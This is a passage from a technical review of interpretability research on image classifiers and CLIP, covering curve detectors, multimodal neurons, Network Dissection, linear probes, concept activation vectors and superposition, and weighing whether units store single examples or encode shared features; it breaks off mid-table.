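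The researchers also used drawings to test whether the unit detects curves or anything that points the right way. Straight edges excited it somewhat, which makes sense if an edge is a curve with a very large radius. Sharp corners excited it when one of their two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners step by step. The detector is also fragile, since barely visible changes in a drawing's direction or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

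To compare the ten units, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of them. Each unit's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle, and as one unit stopped firing, the next one started.

Drawings ruled out the clock explanation for unit 379, but they can also mislead. In drawings, unit 406 in the following layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

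### From edges to curves in the weights

The weights show how the network gets from pixels to a curve. Most first-layer units respond to colour contrasts or short edges. The edge units, called Gabor filters, each fire on an edge at one angle and position with a particular side dark. Some second-layer units add together Gabor filters that have the same angle but opposite dark sides, so they respond whichever side is darker. About a quarter of third-layer units respond to longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves made of short edge segments. The fourth layer has larger curve detectors, which also fire weakly on curves facing the opposite way, but this extra response is gone in the fifth layer.

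Each curve detector in the fifth layer receives input from the fourth through a five-by-five grid of weights for each fourth-layer unit. Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights form an arc in the grid connecting an early curve detector to a later one that prefers the same direction. The later unit therefore fires when small curves lie along the path of a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite direction have negative weights along the same arc, which would cancel the weak response to curves facing the wrong way. The grids of the other curve detectors have the same pattern, rotated to match the direction each one prefers.

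If a curve detector had stored a piece of one clock, its weights should show traces of that clock's colours and texture. The largest weights instead describe an arc in general. The researchers don't understand the role of many smaller weights, so the weights alone can't rule out that something else occasionally makes the detector fire.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the same plan. Its units responded to drawn curves of many radii and directions approximately as GoogLeNet's did. This network was never trained on any image and so contains no stored examples, which shows that this kind of response does not depend on them.

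Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. The detectors in the Places365 networks cannot be memories of an ImageNet photograph, because those networks never trained on ImageNet. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

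### The missing angles

The ten units do not cover every direction equally well. Plots of their responses by angle have two large gaps and some smaller ones. The OpenAI researchers suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different directions, help fill these gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) looked for curve detectors that are not single units in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, on the network's first five layers and tested the directions with the same kind of drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known units, and others responded to curves at angles where no unit did. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten ranges of activation.

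One double curve unit, number 359, split mainly into three directions. Two of them each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. As the penalty rose, the peak activation of the double-curve direction fell and the peaks of the single-curve directions grew. Gorton describes the study as a very early report based on examples, so it does not show how often such splits succeed.

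Gorton's result suggests that the network also represents the missing angles, spread over several units, rather than having learned only a few isolated curves. But a sparse autoencoder could also cut one continuous property into arbitrary pieces, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that it did so here. Their method can give one feature a group of directions instead of a single direction. One group of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every angle.

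As a drawn curve turns through all angles $\theta$, the group's contribution $m(\theta)$ to the layer's activations traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn:

$$m(\theta) \approx c + \sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\left(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

Here $c$, $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed lists of numbers, one entry per unit. The waves with $\omega = 1$, $2$ and $3$ account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. A unit that depends mostly on the wave with $\omega = 2$ gives the same response when a curve is rotated by half a turn, so it responds the same way to upward and downward curves. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve units respond to two opposite directions.

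On this account, the ten units and Gorton's extra detectors are all parts of one continuous representation of angle, so the number of curve detectors depends on how they are counted. The finding strengthens the case for a shared feature because the activations change smoothly between angles, whereas a set of stored examples would more naturally give separate peaks.

The families might also partly reflect the judgment of the people who grouped the units. The OpenAI researchers sorted all 1,056 units of the first five layers by hand and considered some of their families merely convenient groupings. A second paper, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), automated the grouping by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder on activations from rotated and mirrored copies of each image. The resulting features fell into clusters that largely matched the families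 found by hand. A curve feature matched itself only after a rotation of 360 degrees, and a line feature after 180, as their geometry requires.

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, a very different kind of network that divides a picture into square patches and passes information between them. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three of these networks and annotated 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of one network, they found features that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles. An early feature that detected L-shaped corners was less general, because it failed when the edge of a patch cut through the corner.

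### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet classifiers have to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and GoogLeNet has many units that detect parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced how the network combines these units into a dog-head detector that works whichever way the dog faces.

The circuit covers four layers. Earlier units respond to features such as eyes, snouts and fur, including fur that parts in a particular direction. Over three layers, the network combines these features in two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway have negative weights to their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between the two. Later units take input from both pathways.

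A simplified version has two inputs, $l$ for evidence of a head facing left and $r$ for evidence of a head facing right:

$$L = \max(0,\, l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\, r - l), \qquad H = L + R$$

If a photograph gives $l = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, the final unit $H$ outputs 0.8, as it does for the mirrored photograph. A jumble of dog parts with $l = r = 0.9$ gives zero. This simple version would also miss a dog facing the camera, but the real network also has more direct connections from the parts to the later head units.

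The weights are also positioned so that units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

A fur detector would not need separate left and right pathways or weights that depend on where the snout is. The layout is therefore evidence against an objection that Olah and colleagues take seriously, that supposed object detectors really detect a texture that usually comes with the object. That objection was correct for the GoogLeNet unit in the previous section that turned out to detect fur. The layout is also hard to reconcile with stored photographs, since it combines parts that occur in many dogs and treats the two directions the same way.

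Still, the evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the curve detectors. *Zoom In* presents the weights, feature visualisations and photographs, but gives no measurements of how often the final unit fires on dog heads and how often on other things. Olah and colleagues suggested rendering dog heads from many angles with a 3D model, and planned to edit the weights to check their account. If the account is right, removing the left-facing pathway should reduce the response to new photographs of left-facing dogs and leave the response to right-facing ones largely unchanged.

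### One person in photographs, drawings and writing

CLIP is an OpenAI system with an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would get matching representations. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked at units near the end of the image network and found some that respond to one person or character in several media.

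One such unit responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, to a picture of the word "spider", and to actual spiders. A unit in GoogLeNet that detects people, by comparison, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. Goh and colleagues compare the CLIP units with a human brain cell that neuroscientists reported in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

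The best-studied person unit responds to images of Donald Trump, including caricatures and effigies in many styles, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Goh and colleagues took about 650 images from all levels of the unit's activation and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They then searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches at a microphone and kept only those that showed the face clearly. The unit fired most strongly for Trump and more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

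These results make the unit a shared feature under the definition used here. The labelled images came from a held-out set, but famous photographs circulate in many copies, so some may also have been in the training data, as may some of the photographs from the web search. Even so, copies of one portrait can't explain why the unit also responds to caricatures and hats. The unit depends on what the training data contained about Trump, but it doesn't store a particular picture of him. Leaving any single photograph out of training should therefore make little difference to it, though leaving out everything about him presumably would change it.

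Whether a person has their own unit seems to depend on how much material there is about them. Most people CLIP can identify have no such unit, and a combination of units represents them instead. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version of CLIP they examined. The training data dates from 2019, and they think data from 2016 would probably have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton.

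The name "Trump" is less certain, because the unit may detect a topic, with the man himself as the strongest example. Goh and colleagues accept this reading and compare such units to the topic features that language models learn. Training on captions would naturally produce these units, since the captions of a portrait, a cartoon and a campaign hat can all include the same name.

Another unit responds to different subjects at different strengths. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength activations were much more common, and the images that produced them were linked mostly by the ethnicity of the people in them.

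CLIP's responses to writing also affect its output. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, a classifier built on CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%, and the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. In a more direct test, they raised the activation of units for emotions while CLIP processed a blank image, and CLIP then matched the image more closely to the corresponding emotion word. They report no such test for the Trump unit.

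### A sample of fifty units

The researchers chose all of these units because they looked interesting, so they are weak evidence about the typical unit. To get a fairer picture, Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the same layer of CLIP. They judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense alone, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. They based these judgements largely on feature visualisations and top-activating images, so the units they judged interpretable would not necessarily pass the tests that the curve detectors passed.

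A later study, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2025), followed each unit's effect on CLIP's output through the layers after it and found that the effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. A unit that responded to only one photograph would be this selective, but so would a unit that responded to a person or a type of building, because 2% of a 50,000-image set is 1,000 images.

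CLIP may represent some things without a dedicated unit. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco unit but found none, and they could not break the city down into units for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction across many units, or some more complicated structure, carries the information.

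## Checking units and layers against labelled concepts

Checking a single unit as closely as the curve and person units were checked could take hundreds of hand-labelled images, so surveying a whole network requires a test that doesn't need a person to judge every unit. One option is to have a program compare each unit's activations with outlines that people have already drawn around objects and materials in pictures. Another is to train a small classifier on the activations of a whole layer, which can also find concepts spread over many units, as San Francisco may be in CLIP.

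### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each unit on how well its activations outline a concept such as "dog" or "brick". The researchers merged several existing datasets into Broden, a collection of roughly 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to specific pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

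For each unit $k$, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
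5. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$, and repeat this for every concept.

The score for each pair of unit and concept is the intersection over union, the area that the mask and the label share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images that have a label of the same category as $c$. A perfect outline would score 1. The unit takes the label of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, and a layer's total is the number of different labels among its units.

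Suppose that a miniature Broden has 100 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, or a million pixels in total, and that aeroplanes cover 20,000 of them. The threshold gives the unit a mask of 5,000 pixels. If 3,000 of those are on aeroplanes, the score is

$$\frac{3{,}000}{5{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 3{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

and the unit counts as an aeroplane detector. Even a unit whose whole mask was on aeroplanes would score only 0.25, because its mask is a quarter of the size of the labelled area. The cut-off is low for this reason, but it lets in weak matches. An overlap of 962 pixels is enough to pass. Such a unit would leave 95% of the aeroplane area unmarked, and 81% of its mask would be on other things.

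The small mask also favours small concepts. If a concept covers a share $s$ of the pixels, no unit can score much above $0.005/s$, so no unit can match a concept that fills more than about an eighth of the pixels. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried larger masks and found that more units then matched broad concepts such as colours. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses with the small mask, but both matched "brown" best with a larger one.

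### Concepts by layer, training task and architecture

To check the automatic labels, the researchers asked people to describe the units of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers. It had trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. People wrote a phrase for each unit after looking at the patches that excited it most, and raters accepted or rejected the phrase. Zhou and colleagues counted the units with accepted descriptions:

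| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total accepted | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

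For these same units, raters found the automatic label a good description in 37% of cases in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. A second group of raters accepted the human descriptions in 82% and 91% of cases. Some disagreements are close calls, such as a fourth-layer unit that people labelled "windows" and the program labelled "chequered".

The 62 units in the last layer without an accepted description might store single images, respond to several unrelated things, or detect something that is hard to put into words. Network Dissection can't show which, because Broden includes only labels that apply to at least ten images. A unit that stored one photograph would have no matching label and would get a low score, as would a unit that detected a concept missing from Broden.

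The training task affects which concepts a network's units detect. In networks of the same design, training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires.

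ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These totals favour networks with more units. VGG had the most relative to the number of units in the layer. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units added detectors for many more concepts, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more.

In AlexNet, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. That is 2.56 million images, or about one pass through Places205, so the network had processed most photographs only once. This makes it unlikely that units first store single photographs and later generalise from them, although it doesn't rule out storage later in training.

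### Object detectors in networks that never learned object names

Scene classifiers are a useful test because their training labels name places, not the things in them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that such networks still develop units for objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined this in a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. It used a revised version of Network Dissection, with held-out images, a mask of 1% of positions, and outlines drawn by a second network instead of by people. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 object parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

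Unit 150 in the last of these layers matched aeroplanes with a score of 0.09. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways, but not aeroplanes. The researchers then showed the network images from ImageNet, which has two aeroplane classes and shares no images with the scene collection. They classified an image as an aeroplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of aeroplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so guessing gives 50%. A unit that had stored one photograph of a runway could not identify aeroplanes this accurately in a different collection.

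The 2020 study also tested whether the network uses these units, by setting them to zero. To find the units that matter most for recognising ski resorts, the researchers removed one unit at a time and measured the damage on training images. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then measured accuracy on held-out images:

| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
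|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. Removing units should have this effect if they encode shared features, since the damage extends to a whole class of new photographs. The units that mattered to many scenes also tended to match their concepts best.

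### Random directions and rotated layers

Giving each unit a label assumes that single units are the right thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had questioned this four years before Network Dissection. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that image $x$ produces in a layer. A search for a unit's top-activating images looks for

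$$x' = \arg\max_{x\in \mathcal{I}}\; \phi(x)\cdot e_i$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of held-out images and $e_i$ is a list with a 1 for unit $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which gives every unit a random weight. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. For example, one direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its separate units.

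Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating a layer. Units A and C from the invented example in the first section, which detect spaniels and lorries, show what a rotation does. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$A' = \frac{A + C}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad C' = \frac{C - A}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new unit $A'$ fires on both spaniels and lorries. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can recover the original values as $A = (A' - C')/\sqrt{2}$ and $C = (A' + C')/\sqrt{2}$. If meaningful directions were everywhere, as Szegedy and colleagues believed, the rotated units should match about as many concepts as the original ones.

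Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of concepts that the units matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, but more in the scene network, which had more detectors to start with. They also froze the layers up to and including the rotated one and retrained the later ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the rotation hardly affected what the later layers could learn.

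The two groups probably disagreed because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked by eye at the few images that activate a direction most, whereas Network Dissection compares masks over the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads, yet it overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did. A direction's top images can clearly show a concept even when the direction matches that concept poorly in other images, as in the experiments on predicting a unit from its pictures.

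The result shows that training aligns some concepts with single units, but it does not show that units are the best directions to examine. It also shows that a low count of concept detectors is not evidence of stored examples. The rotated network gives the same output as the original for every image, so it has memorised exactly as much, though its units match only a fifth as many labelled concepts.

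### Misses and false alarms

A unit can pass the overlap test and still be a poor guide to whether its concept is present. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured this by counting whole images instead of pixels. They recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most activated unit 1199 in the sixth layer, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which made the unit look like a Monarch detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the collection's 1,241 Monarch photographs, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all.

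Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies and lets in other images. To choose a threshold, Gale and colleagues maximised

$$\text{informedness} = \text{hit rate} + \text{correct-rejection rate} - 1$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The unit reached 0.82, yet about 99% of the images above the threshold showed something other than a Monarch. Much of this is due to rarity. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the photographs, so a unit that fired on 90% of them and on only 10% of everything else would still have more than 98% false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to the aeroplane unit with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of image, it would pick out about 144 wrong images for every two aeroplanes in a typical thousand from ImageNet.

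Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units in three networks that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Some of the units with the best overlap or the most buses among their top images were:

| Network and training set | Unit | Overlap with "bus" | Buses that excite it | Other images that excite it | Buses in its top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
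| VGG-16, scenes | 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 191 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 824 | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |

No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images. The last row is the strongest evidence against Network Dissection, because that unit overlapped with "bus" more than any other unit in its network but had no bus among its top images. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, and that the units respond to unknown features that occur somewhat more often with the object.

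The figures for unit 20 of VGG-16 count against the label "bus", but they don't favour stored examples. The network had trained only on scene photographs, yet the unit activated on 99% of buses from a different collection, and its average activation was ten times higher on them than on other images. Buses made up 0.3% of the test images and 53% of the hundred that activated the unit most. A unit that had stored one photograph of a bus would not activate on most of the 300 buses. The dispute is about how closely the shared feature matches the word "bus", and a feature such as "large box with a row of windows" would produce similar figures.

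Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) raised a different objection in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, using 500,000 adversarial images, each designed to make several networks give a chosen wrong answer. Unit 147 in a late layer of VGG-16, which had seemed to detect birds' heads, fired on altered pictures of other objects that the network now classified as birds, and did not fire on altered pictures of real birds. Dong and colleagues infer that such units respond to recurring patches that help the network choose a class, not to the object itself. A recurring patch is still a shared feature, though a less robust one than the label "bird head" implies. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found a similar effect when an attack made a network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow and tree units fell, and those of the bed and sofa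 units rose.

Broden's limited vocabulary causes the method to miss some concepts that units detect. Zhou and colleagues point out that Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and that a unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a match. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

### Linear probes

A probe removes the restriction to single units. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached one to each of many layers. If $h_k$ is the list of activations in layer $k$, the probe computes

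$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Each row of $W$ holds one weight per activation and produces a score for one class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The classes can be the network's own or any others for which the researcher has labelled images.

In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. The error falls because later layers put information about the picture into a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. A weighted sum of raw pixels can't separate lions from zebras, but a weighted sum can do so once earlier layers have computed something like manes and stripes. Later layers can't contain more information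 about the picture than earlier ones, since they compute everything from them. High probe error therefore doesn't mean that a layer lacks the information.

Accuracy on held-out images is evidence for a shared representation because the probe applies the same weights to every image. If a layer had one unit for each of 1,000 training photographs, and each unit fired only on its own photograph, a probe could fit any labels to those photographs by setting each unit's weight separately. But no unit would fire on a new photograph, so the probe would give every new photograph the same answer. For the probe to do better than chance on new photographs of lions, the layer has to respond to them in some of the same ways as it does to the lions in the training photographs.

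The held-out images must be new to the network as well as to the probe. If a network has memorised random labels for its whole training set, its last layer separates the training images by those labels. A probe trained on half of those images would score well on the other half, even though the labels follow no pattern.

### Controls for what the probe itself has learned

A probe has its own weights, and there can be many of them. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, which gives 100,352 activations per image. With $d$ activations, a linear probe can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of up to $d+1$ images, as long as their activation vectors are affinely independent. So 100% training accuracy on a few hundred images is not evidence that the layer represents the concept. Alain and Bengio reduce the number of inputs by averaging each channel over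 all positions or by using a random subset of the activations.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, the researcher shuffles the labels, trains the same probe on the same activations, and records its training accuracy. Accuracy on held-out images should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the test images probably include copies of training images, or the network has trained on the test images. Such memorisation happens in practice, as when the single layer that Becker and colleagues added to an ImageNet classifier learned most of their arbitrary labels.

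An untrained network provides a different baseline, the accuracy a probe can reach when the layers have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Although every layer had random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network. Random layers produce many new combinations of the pixels, and some of them are useful for an easy task. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence of what training added. The baseline matters less for hard tasks. In an eight-layer ImageNet network, three or more layers with random weights left the later layers with almost nothing to learn from.

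### Concept activation vectors

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a test of whether it does. To study stripes, the researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear probe on their activations in layer $l$ to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the unit vector that is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

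The next step is to measure whether moving an image's activations a little way along this vector would raise the score for a class, such as "zebra". If $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ computes the score of class $k$ from them, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

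The final score is the share of the images of that class for which the sensitivity is positive. If the class has $n$ images and the sensitivity is positive for $n^{+}$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n^{+}}{n}$$

If adding stripes would raise the zebra score for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8, regardless of how large each effect is.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. A direction unrelated to zebras should point towards the class about as often as away from it, giving an average score of 0.5. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" at first got a high score for zebras but failed the test. In every layer that passed, "striped" was the most important of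 the textures they compared.

The concept pictures don't have to come from the network's training set. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms influence the score for "dumbbell", a class whose feature visualisation had also included an arm. If a direction learned from other pictures raises the score for most images of a class, the network is using something that those pictures share with the class. A single stored example could hardly have this effect. Kim and colleagues also found that the probes' accuracy on held-out pictures was high in every layer for colours and rose towards the output for objects and people.

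"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked its method on networks whose behaviour could be established in another way. The networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and in some versions of the training set many captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much they relied on the objects. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the concept scores matched this result. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied with the share of wrong captions, and the concept scores changed accordingly.

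The vector can still represent something other than the researcher intended. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. The probe had learned whatever separated pictures of chief executives from random pictures, including their suits. Comparison with random concept sets can't detect this problem, because suits are a real and consistent difference between the pictures of chief executives and the random ones.

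### Moving layers to a new task

Copying part of a network into another one tests all the features in a layer together, named or not. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer network on each half, then copied the first $n$ layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new later layers on B. If the frozen layers mainly held memories of the photographs in A, they would be of little use for B, which has different photographs and classes.

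A copied layer can also fail for a reason unrelated to its content. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and new later layers may not find the same fit. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B again. With $a_B$ for the accuracy of the original network B, and $a_{BB}(n)$ and $a_{AB}(n)$ for the networks with $n$ layers copied from B and from A, the loss splits into two parts:

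$$a_B - a_{AB}(n) = \underbrace{a_B - a_{BB}(n)}_{\text{broken fit between layers}} + \underbrace{a_{BB}(n) - a_{AB}(n)}_{\text{features specific to A}}$$

The first two layers transferred to the new task with almost no loss from the original accuracy of 62.5%. The third layer lost a little accuracy, and later layers lost more. Most of the loss came from the broken fit between neighbouring layers for layers three to five, and from features specific to the first task, A, for layers six and seven.

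The loss depended on how different the tasks were. With seven frozen layers, it was about 8% for the random split and 25% for the split between natural and man-made things. Even in the second case, copied layers worked better than random ones. "Specific" here means specific to a set of classes, not to single photographs. A unit for dog fur helps little with classifying lorries, but it still detects a feature that dogs share. The small loss in the random split fits this reading, since both halves contained breeds of dog and species of cat.

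In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues tracked single units while all layers kept learning. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept, and most of the other 117 switched to one that looked similar. Two units for dogs became units for horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

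Transfer experiments measure how useful a frozen layer is for new images, not whether it also contains traces of the images it was trained on. The 2026 experiments with probes and arbitrary labels, described in the first section, suggest that a layer can have both useful features and such traces. Ketha and Ramaswamy found frozen layers that were useful for new images even in networks trained partly on wrong labels. Becker and colleagues found traces of individual training photographs in a classifier's last activations. Yosinski and colleagues had found late features of this kind to be the most specific to their task.

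## Units that respond to several things, and attempts to separate them

A layer can be useful for new images even when many of its single units have no obvious meaning. One GoogLeNet channel, mentioned in the section on feature visualisation, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and they made up 18% of the sample of 50 CLIP units. The GoogLeNet channel might have stored one photograph of a cat, one of a fox and one of a car. The main rival explanation is that the network represents cats, foxes and cars as shared features but has too few units to give every feature its own.

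### More features than units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rival explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in detail. A layer with $m$ units can have only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. According to this hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have units. The directions then overlap, so each unit helps represent several features, and the presence of one feature slightly alters the readings of the others.

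Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to draw, with three features in a layer of two units. The directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the layer's activations $h$ and the value read back for feature $i$ are

$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3, \qquad \hat f_i = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot h)$$

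Let the three features be "dog", "lorry" and "brick wall", each with strength 1 when present. (Activations in this layer can be negative.)

| In the picture | Activations of the two units | Dog, read back | Lorry, read back | Brick wall, read back |
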